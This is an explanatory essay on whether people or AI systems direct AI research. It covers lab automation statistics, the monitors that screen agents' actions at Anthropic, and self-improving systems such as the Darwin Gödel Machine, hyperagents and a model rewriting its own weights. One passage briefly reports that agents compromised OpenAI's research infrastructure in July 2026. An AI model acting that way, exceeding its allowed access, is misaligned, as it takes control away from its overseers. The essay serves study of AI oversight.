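# Human-directed and AI-directed routes to more capable AI, and how well reasoning models can plan AI research

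## How AI research is done and what it means to direct it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text and, with further training, to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, improve them through research. Their staff form an idea about what would make the next model better, test it on a small scale, and use what works in the next large model. AI systems now do a growing share of that work. More capable AI can therefore come about with people choosing what to research and AI systems doing much of the labour, or with AI systems choosing the research as well.

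### How a language model improves

Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous body of text. For each token (a word or a piece of one), an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Researchers measure the model's error as a "loss", which is the average, over all tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. With logarithms to base 2, the loss on a token is 2 bits if the model gave the right token a probability of one quarter, and 1 bit if it gave a probability of one half. Researchers measure the loss on text kept out of training, because a model can memorise text it has already seen.

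Post-training turns the text predictor into something people can use. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt (for code, the grader can be a test suite), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This two-stage picture is a simplification. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal for tracking the automation of AI research task by task, rejects sorting the work by training stage because jobs such as writing experiment code recur at every stage and real training processes are much messier.

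Alongside both, developers evaluate models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A single benchmark no longer distinguishes the best models once they score near the top, so the same institute also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for a model's general capability.

Each stage involves many small experiments. A full-scale training run costs too much to use for testing every idea, so researchers try a change on a small model, compare the result with an unchanged baseline, and scale up the changes that work. The change might be a stricter filter for web pages, a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments), or a grader that is harder for a model to fool. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how a successful idea develops at the company. Researchers design the improvement,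 write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate it into the training run of a core model. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest. Much of this is ordinary software work, as Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* points out, and this largely explains why AI systems that write good code became useful to AI researchers so early.

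### The steps of a research project

A project of this sort has six steps. Someone chooses a problem, designs an approach, implements it in code, runs the experiment, interprets the result, and decides what to do next. The last step leads back to an earlier one. After a disappointing result, for example, they may run the experiment again, try another approach, or choose a different problem.

Published breakdowns of AI research divide the work slightly differently. Epoch AI uses the categories decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate, and divides them into more than sixty tasks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power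 among competing ideas. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. In practice, one person often does some of both.

Research direction means deciding which problem to work on, which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the results. Execution means writing the code, running the experiment and reporting the results once someone has made those decisions. Some tasks involve both. When a researcher compares nine training runs, for example, drawing the chart is execution, while judging whether it shows a real improvement or a fluke is direction.

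Researchers use the term "research taste" for skill at directing research, which means picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end as part of taste. Taste is hard to measure because feedback is slow and incomplete. A researcher who drops an idea seldom finds out what it would have yielded.

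### Who decides, as opposed to who writes the code

In human-directed research, people make the decisions about direction, even if AI systems carry out most of the work. In AI-directed research, an AI system makes those decisions, whether or not people approve or audit them.

Under these definitions, who writes the code does little to determine whether research is human-directed or AI-directed. Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and in the same essay describes large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Anthropic's research is therefore human-directed, though its execution is heavily automated.

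An AI system can be rated as "leading" a research task even when a person requested the work. Epoch AI rates each research task from 0 (AI plays no part) to 5 (AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement). At level 4, "leads", the AI system completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and corrects. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic applied this scale to its own records and put 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026. Anthropic said that at level 5 the system would also have to identify the problem, and that the company had found no area of its research at that level.

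Approving research is also separate from directing it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) classify systems by who validates an improvement: a person who reviews each change, an automatic signal with people auditing the outcomes, or the system alone. They acknowledge that this scheme takes the objective as given. A loop can run with no human review and still serve a goal that people picked, and an AI system could pick the goal while a person signs off on every result. Approval and direction can overlap, since a manager who reads ten proposals from an AI system and funds two of them is still directing to some degree, while one who approves all ten unread is not.

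### Three levels of direction

Directing research involves decisions at three levels. The narrowest is which setting to change in the next experiment, given the results of the last one. The next is which approach to take, such as whether to reduce a high error rate with better data or a better optimiser. The broadest is which problem to work on, including whether the team should spend time on error rate at all. Anthropic describes the careers of its own staff in similar terms. New employees carry out a task that someone else has specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and work out the method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

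A laboratory can delegate one level and keep the others. Autoresearch, a small public software project, lets a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs by itself) choose experiments within tight limits. As *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* explains, the agent edits a single file that holds a small model and its training procedure. It trains the model for five minutes, measures the error on held-out text, and keeps the edit if the error has fallen. It then tries another edit, and may repeat this all night. Because the agent is allowed to change the architecture as well as the settings, it also has some say over the approach. A person wrote the instructions, fixed the time budget and chose the measure of success.

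Delegation went further in A-Evolve-Training, which Chen and colleagues single out as the closest published case to an AI system developing a model from end to end. Over several weeks and four rounds, with no person in the loop, it proposed changes to the data and training recipe of a 30-billion-parameter model, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the top human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. People had still set the objective and the range of changes it could make.

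*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, finds that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda. The finding is limited to disclosed systems because outsiders see only what companies choose to publish.

There is reason to expect the choice of problem to be the hardest level to hand over. Chen and colleagues split setting direction into two parts, first choosing what deserves evaluation and then verifying whether a proposed direction was a good one. Better checkers help only with the second part. An agent in the autoresearch loop learns every five minutes whether it has lowered the error on held-out text, but it has no comparable check on whether lowering that error was a worthwhile goal.

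### One project by two routes

Suppose a team wants a small model to reach a lower error for the same compute, meaning the same amount of processing in training. The model has 100 million parameters and the team trains it on 2 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the budget is 6 × 100 million × 2 billion, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The team may change anything except that total. Its current recipe gives a loss of 3.30. (The project and its numbers are invented.)

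On the human-directed route, a research lead picks the problem because the company needs a cheap model. A researcher suspects that near-duplicate web pages are wasting part of the budget, and chooses a stricter data filter over a new optimiser. She asks a coding agent to build the filter at three strengths and train three models at each. The agent writes the code, launches nine runs, fixes one that crashes and returns a table showing that the middle setting lowers the loss to 3.24. The researcher reads a sample of the discarded pages and finds that the filter removed most of the computer code. The held-out text contains hardly any code, so this damage could not show up in the loss. She asks for a second test set and another round of runs before anyone scales the filter up.

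On the AI-directed route, the code, the nine runs and the table may be the same, but an AI system read the records of earlier runs, decided that duplicate pages were the likely cause and chose the filter. It also has to decide what 3.24 means. If it inspects the discarded pages, it adds the second test set by itself. Otherwise, it keeps the filter and bases the next ten experiments on it, and people may not discover the mistake until the finished model turns out to be poor at programming.

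| Step | People direct | People set the problem, an AI system directs the rest | An AI system directs throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | Research lead | Research lead | AI system |
| Design the approach | Researcher | AI system | AI system |
| Implement | AI system | AI system | AI system |
| Run | AI system | AI system | AI system |
| Interpret the result | Researcher | AI system | AI system |
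| Decide what comes next | Researcher | AI system, within the given problem | AI system, which may also drop the problem |

An AI system has avoided a real version of the trap in this example. Chen and colleagues report that, partway through its run, A-Evolve-Training detected that candidate models were reaching record scores on its own development metric without any gain on the external target. It changed its search policy and began to count a high score on that metric as evidence against a candidate. This is one episode in one system, but it involved deciding what a result means, the kind of decision that sceptics doubt AI systems can make.

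The team could also state its gain as the compute that the new recipe needs to reach the old loss of 3.30. Toner and colleagues note that some companies have begun to track progress this way because it expresses many unrelated improvements as one quantity.

### Reasoning models and the older idea of self-improvement

Until recently, the right-hand columns of that table were hypothetical. Early chatbots began answering immediately, so any planning had to happen within the answer itself. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before it answers or acts. OpenAI released the first widely used one, a preview of its o1 model, in September 2024, and other developers soon followed. Such a model can list several possible experiments, work out what each would reveal, find a flaw and start again. Planning research requires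 the same steps, but a model that writes out these steps does not necessarily plan well.

Models also became able to complete longer tasks over the same period. Anthropic, citing measurements by the evaluation organisation METR, reports the length of software task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The figure was about four minutes for Anthropic's best model of March 2024, an hour and a half for a model a year later, and twelve hours for one a year after that. Reasoning training was one of several causes. It makes little sense to ask whether a system can choose experiments if it cannot carry one out, and by 2026 that obstacle had largely gone.

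Companies then made automating research an explicit goal. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that OpenAI had made such a system its guiding aim and was bringing together its work on reasoning models and agents to build it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached an intermediate goal, an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, so the milestone concerns executing research rather than directing it.

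The idea that machines might design their successors is much older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design even better machines. He predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Recursive self-improvement is the modern term for a process in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. The term is used loosely, as Cunningham (2026) shows by comparing some thirty publications in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes weak loops that involve people as arguably already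 under way. Human-directed research can sustain this weaker kind of loop, since each model helps people build the next. The maximalist version requires AI systems to direct research at all three levels, at least for the problems that arise in building a successor.

Some people think the human-directed route is powerful enough by itself. In their view, most progress comes from scaling things up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so people who choose the problems and hand over everything else will still see their progress compound. Others expect AI systems to take over direction too, because research taste may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. Sceptics answer that current models cannot choose problems or judge results, and that faster execution will not give them that judgement. Sceptics can fully accept the case for human-directed research, so the main disagreement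 is over whether models can learn taste through the kind of training that produced their other skills. Evidence may be slow to settle this. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants who expected rapid automation and those who expected a plateau could each explain away the other side's best observations.

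## Human-directed research: how laboratories work now and the case for it

OpenAI and Anthropic both run human-directed research, and in 2026 both published figures on how they divide the work between people and AI. Both sets of figures broadly show AI systems doing much of the coding and a fast-growing share of the experimental work, while people pick the goals. Both companies were reporting on themselves, so it matters what each counted and how. Toner and colleagues warn that evidence on research automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases like these.

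### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

The research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 works under human direction, and some of its tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which it also describes as working under human supervision.

The company measured how much effort its agents put in. Until June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than the people there worked. By mid-August they were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. That comes to about 25 hours of agent time for each day that a person works, or roughly one agent running around the clock per researcher. The median researcher was using more than $600 of processing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the heaviest tenth were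 using more than $7,000. ("Researcher" is a broad term here. It includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.)

These figures measure time and spending, which do not translate directly into output. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in six hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but agents can explain only part of the increase because OpenAI's compute had grown a good deal since 2025.

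OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output, measured in tokens, into Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January the largest category was research and infrastructure code. Every category grew between January and August, and the agents now do much more monitoring of training runs and give much more technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

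High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, but token counts are a crude measure of who directs research. A decision to abandon a line of work can be written in one sentence, while the code for a single experiment can run to thousands of lines, so agents could influence many decisions without producing much planning text. The count also covers only coding agents, so it may miss planning that researchers do with ordinary chatbots.

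OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for this, since the intern works under direction, but it means that in most of these cases the researcher did not simply hand over the task and collect the finished result.

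### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measurements meant to let the public follow AI development. One is the share of AI research that AI systems perform, and the others concern the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute. Anthropic calculates that share with a prototype it calls the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's six-level scale. The last column below gives invented examples involving the team that wanted to filter near-duplicate web pages out of its training data.

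| Level | Name | The AI system's part | In the duplicate-filter project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | None | The researcher writes the filter herself |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | She asks a chatbot how other groups define a near-duplicate |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A coding tool drafts some functions and she checks each one |
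| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent writes the filter, and she sets its strength and plans the runs |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks whether filtering duplicates helps, and an agent designs the test, runs it and reports back |
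| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the duplicates, builds and tests a filter, and adds it to the recipe |

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report by Soni, gives a similar starting point of 1% in March. According to Mint, more than 90% of the work in August was at level 3 or level 4, and none was at level 5. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves at least 64% at level 3, where a person still makes the decisions.

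Level 4 is harder to classify. An agent that turns "does filtering duplicates help?" into a set of experiments has chosen the approach, which is part of directing research, though a person chose the problem and can reject the answer. That 26% therefore probably includes some of the narrower kinds of direction by agents, but an outsider cannot tell how much.

No work is at level 5, partly because Anthropic reads that level more strictly and also expects the system to find the problem itself. An agent that ran a whole project alone after someone assigned it would apparently not qualify.

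The 26% figure is uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, and a Claude model may be generous about work that Claude did. They used internal records such as Slack messages, which may leave out decisions that people made in conversation and so make the AI system's part look larger. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on this scale "quite subjective". The line between levels 3 and 4 depends on how closely someone was directing, so modestly looser supervision across many tasks could move a lot of work across it at once. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain most of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like this one from inside the company.

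METR, an outside group, spent part of 2026 studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That fits with an empty level 5. McCandlish also said that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the report, and accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

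### Code, and a test with a fixed target

Delegation has gone furthest in coding. In May 2026, Anthropic could attribute more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code to Claude, up from the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic considers the newer figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and the lines not credited to Claude include files that were generated by other software, not typed by people. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report as crediting Claude with a "large majority" of merged code.

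The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Its only evidence on quality is the opinions of its staff, who do not fully agree. Many thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

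In one incident at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging flag that was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and a person would have needed an estimated two to three days. Claude worked out the whole method, but choosing the problem required no taste because the crashes were obviously important.

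When carrying out work takes less human time, people also change which goals they think are worth setting. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic lists the job among those that would not have been done without Claude.

Anthropic's clearest measurement of execution is a test it repeats with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3x faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52x faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

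As Anthropic acknowledges, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result gives no reason to expect real training runs to become 52 times faster. The company suggests comparing the models with each other and with the human researcher on the same task. The human comparison is also limited, because it doesn't show how far a person would get in a week.

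The test measures how well a model pursues a goal that people set. They decided that speed was worth having and wrote the checks that define correct code. Claude chooses which edit to try next, so it directs the work in the narrowest sense, but timing the code shows almost immediately whether the choice was good. A model could score 52x without being able to judge whether the team should be working on speed.

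### Why keep the decisions with people

Even if AI systems could also choose the problems and interpret the results, there would still be a case for leaving those decisions to people. The first argument is that this would slow research only slightly, because most of the speed gained from AI comes from execution.

Anthropic's essay argues that ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. Its two examples are the Transformer, the network design that current language models use, and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. Between such ideas, progress depends mostly on how fast researchers can run experiments, how many they can run at once and how quickly they get the results. On this view, setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If AI systems take over the rest, each researcher can steer far more projects than before, even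 if the systems never learn to judge which research is worth pursuing.

METR's review suggests that a laboratory can speed up a lot while people still direct the research. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times, and that the speed-up comes mainly from AI systems that help researchers. The review cannot show how much faster Anthropic would go if people stopped directing the research, because Anthropic has not tried it. The work that stays with people limits the total speed.

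The argument from speed would also weaken if AI systems developed better research taste than people. Human direction would then make research worse as well as slower, and it would need a different justification.

Accountability is one reason for humans to direct research. A research lead who decides to build a cheap model can explain the decision to her managers, a regulator or a court, and can lose her job over it. An AI system can produce an explanation, but it does not bear the consequences. Many choices of research problem are also not purely technical. Whether to spend a month's compute on making a model more persuasive or easier to monitor depends on what the company wants the model for, and no benchmark can settle that. OpenAI takes a similar position on the largest question of this type, saying that whether to proceed to full recursive self-improvement must depend on keeping human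 control and on informed democratic choices.

Authority over what runs next also matters in an emergency. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. People could make these decisions because they still controlled the research programme. But a human-directed laboratory is accountable to whoever runs it, and the public may have no say in what that person wants.

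The second ground is that people who look at the results between steps can catch an error before the next experiments build on it. Suppose a project needs ten decisions in a row, an AI system gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single wrong decision spoils the result. The chance of a good result is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a person reviews each decision and catches half of the errors, each step is right 95% of the time and the chance rises to about 60%. If the person catches four errors in five, it rises to about 82%.

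The numbers are invented, and real errors are seldom independent and not always fatal. A bigger weakness is that a second AI system could do the same checking at any hour. The argument favours people only if they notice things that AI reviewers miss. The researcher in the duplicate-filter example did, because she knew what the finished model was for and so thought to check whether the filter was throwing away computer code. OpenAI's intervention data suggest that people still contribute something of this kind on longer tasks, although some of those interventions may have been researchers changing their minds.

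The third argument for human direction is that it helps people understand the models they build. People who chose the experiments know why a training recipe looks the way it does, and if the model later misbehaves, they have some idea where to look. If an AI system made the choices, researchers have to reconstruct its reasons from the records. According to Mint, Anthropic warns that the growing role of AI in development could make increasingly capable systems harder for people to understand or control.

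But setting the goals may not be enough to preserve understanding. One employee at Anthropic, where people set the direction, described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and added, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Researchers who want to understand the work need to stay close to the experiments and read the results themselves. This is much more demanding than picking a goal and approving the final report, and it uses up some of the time that delegation saved.

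### When people cannot keep up

All three benefits depend on people reviewing the work, and there may soon be too much of it to review. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need an eight-hour day to read eight times as much at the same pace. The company also has more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. A laboratory can make work wait for a reviewer, but a rival that waits less may then pull ahead. If its reviewers skim instead, people still approve every decision and the laboratory may look human-directed from the outside, but it loses most of the benefits of human direction.

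Nobody can read everything the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents ran at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An online monitor screens each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system checks transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

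Defenders of human direction can reply that people do not need to read everything. When programmers moved from machine-level instructions to higher-level languages, they stopped reading what the processor executes, and their programs still did roughly what they intended. Similarly, a researcher can review the decisions without reading the code. Nine training runs produce a great deal of code and logs but only one or two decisions. This is a good answer to the problem of volume, but the comparison is a bit generous because a compiler follows fixed rules, while an agent can misread what someone asked for. A reviewer who sees only a summary also depends on the agent to have noticed what mattered. In the duplicate-filter project, every number in the agent's table was correct, but the damage was in the discarded pages.

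AI systems can also help with reviewing. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When the company ran it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a real improvement, since people had missed those bugs, though the other two-thirds would still have got through. By Anthropic's account, its engineers wrote the code in question, so the exercise shows that Claude can find people's mistakes but not whether it can find its own. A model may well overlook in review the same things it overlooked when writing.

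The more promising reply is to accept the delay only at a few points. Agents could choose the settings for small experiments without asking anyone, while a named person reads the evidence and then decides what goes into a large training run. There are far fewer of those decisions, and the runs are slow and expensive enough that a day of reading adds little to the time or cost. Competitors could still skip that day, but the pressure this creates is much smaller than it would be if people tried to check every step.

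Outsiders would still find it hard to tell whether the named person was exercising judgement or just signing. The rate of intervention is some guide. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the hardest tasks, and that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude very likely improved, but users who had stopped checking carefully would also make fewer corrections. That could raise the success rate, because a Claude model judges these sessions and counts one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A laboratory could separate the two explanations by planting known errors in its agents' work and counting how many its researchers catch.

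## AI-directed research: how the loop works and the case for it

The published systems that come closest to AI-directed research all run the same loop. The system proposes a change, builds it, tests it, keeps or discards it, and uses the results so far to choose the next change. The loop is closed if no person has to act between rounds.

Autoresearch, a small project in which a coding agent edits a training script overnight, runs a simple version of this loop. It keeps an edit only if the error falls, so it always builds on its best version so far and can easily get stuck. Suppose two edits would help together, but the first one alone raises the error slightly. The agent discards the first edit and never tries them together. More ambitious systems also keep variants that scored badly and sometimes go back to them.

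### The Darwin Gödel Machine

More than twenty years ago, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite was an improvement. Such proofs are almost impossible to find in practice. For example, a new search tool might help or hinder a coding agent, and nobody can prove in advance which. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment. The system makes the change, then scores the result on a coding benchmark. "Darwin" refers to the population of variants that builds up as it repeats this process.

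The system starts from a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code around it. The code contains the agent's prompts, its tools and its way of working through a task. The system can rewrite this code but cannot touch the model. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of earlier agents.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at the benchmark and suggests one feature that would help.
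3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 benchmark tasks. If it does well enough, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents may go on to a larger set.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The system picks each parent at random, favoring agents with higher scores and fewer working children. Every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked, however low its score. In a slightly simplified version of the formula, an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of working children. An agent that scores 40% and has seven children gets a weight of 0.40 ÷ 8 = 0.05. One that scores 30% and has one child gets 0.30 ÷ 2 = 0.15, so the lower-scoring agent is three times as likely to be the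 next parent.

After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, raised the success rate from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent could only view and replace whole files, but its descendants gave themselves tools to view a few lines and replace a single passage. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a second model choose the best. Human engineers build features like these too. On SWE-bench, the final agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose score the benchmark's organisers had checked.

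The archive seems to matter. Twice in the final agent's line of descent, at rounds 4 and 56, a child scored below its parent, and a system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent built only on the latest one, a single bad edit made later progress harder. When they had the original agent make all the edits, progress soon tapered off. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by how productive a whole branch of descendants is, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

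The improvements also carried over to a model the system had not used during the search. With both agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

People set everything else, including the benchmark, the language model, the rule for picking parents and the conditions for joining the archive. They also assumed that an agent that gets better at the benchmark gets better at improving itself. This is plausible for coding, since the agent improves itself by editing code, but there is no reason to expect it elsewhere. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees.

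### Hyperagents and the editable improvement procedure

Getting better at judging scientific papers does not make an agent better at rewriting its own software. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a fixed procedure to suggest each new feature, and its designers wrote that procedure with coding in mind. They could add a second system to improve the procedure, but that system would then be fixed instead.

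In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Meta and several universities tried to remove this limit. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as judging a paper, and the meta agent edits the program. Because the meta agent is part of the program, it can also edit itself. The archive and the lottery for parents stay as before.

The researchers ran each experiment five times. The table gives the median score on test tasks that the agents had no access to during the search. The exception is the full Polyglot benchmark, which includes some tasks they had practised on.

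| Task | First agent | Best hyperagent | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding exercises (full Polyglot) | 0.084 | 0.267 | 0.307 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which started at 0.142 |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.590 for a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task |
| Writing the scoring rule that trains a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348 for a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task |

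The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 makes the improvement look larger than it was. The first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and random guessing would score about 0.5 if acceptances and rejections were evenly mixed. The hyperagents' lead over the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is also small enough to be chance on both the paper and robot tasks. But people had to write that version's improvement procedure separately for each task, and the hyperagents did about as well without that. They also clearly beat a version whose meta agent could not change, so editing the improvement procedure helped.

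Some of the edits resemble what a careful researcher would do. Hyperagents wrote a tool for tracking scores across generations and a memory for storing conclusions and plans. In one run, a change to the paper-judging agent made it accept 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. Although nobody had told the hyperagent to watch the acceptance rate, it recorded that it had over-corrected and wrote clearer grounds for rejection.

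The researchers then tested whether these habits helped with an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They took meta agents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks, stopped them from editing themselves further, and gave them 50 rounds to build a grader. Their graders reached 0.630, while the original meta agent's stayed at 0.0. Moving only the meta agent to the new task gave 0.620, so nearly all the benefit came from the improvement procedure.

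The advantage shrank in a longer experiment. After 200 rounds with full freedom to edit itself, a hyperagent that started from nothing reached 0.610, while one with earlier experience reached 0.640, a difference that could also be due to chance. Experience on other tasks mostly gave a faster start. Another run began with an existing, well-designed grader, which avoids the problem of wrongly formatted answers. Its best agent raised accuracy on the full set of problems from 0.561 to 0.601. This gain is modest, but it is probably a better guide to what the method adds to good human work.

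Hyperagents still cannot choose their tasks or change how the researchers score them. In the main experiments, they also could not change the rule for picking parents. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that when the researchers let hyperagents change this rule, their versions beat random choice but not the human-written rule. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

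Both systems improve the software around a model that someone else trained, and people set their goals. Neither trains a new frontier model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers would like future agents to rewrite their own training scripts, but left this out because training a large model takes so much compute. A-Evolve-Training did retrain its model, also for a goal that people had set.

### A model that edited its own weights

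In a November 2026 preprint, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues describe a more direct kind of self-modification. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights (parameters) access to those weights and asked it to improve itself. In each session, the model saw its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, wrote code to inspect and change its weights, and could run itself up to 20 times to see what an edit did. The researchers blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning. When the model had an edit ready, their software tested it on problems the model could not see, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it.

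The researchers report eight sessions under this procedure. The model submitted an edit in three of them, and the researchers tested these edits on 490 new problems. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised it by 4.0 percentage points, and the third by 0.5, which could be chance. In three of the other five sessions, the model rejected every edit it tried, and in two it withdrew an edit after the final check showed almost no gain. Two sessions under an earlier version of the procedure also ended with nothing submitted.

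Every session started from the original weights, although the abstract describes each edit as "improving on the last". The session with the 6.6-point gain did not build on the one with the 4.0-point gain, and came after it only by chance. In the reverse order, the model in use would have got worse, because each submitted edit replaced the one before. The experiment therefore doesn't show gains accumulating across rounds, which recursive self-improvement would require.

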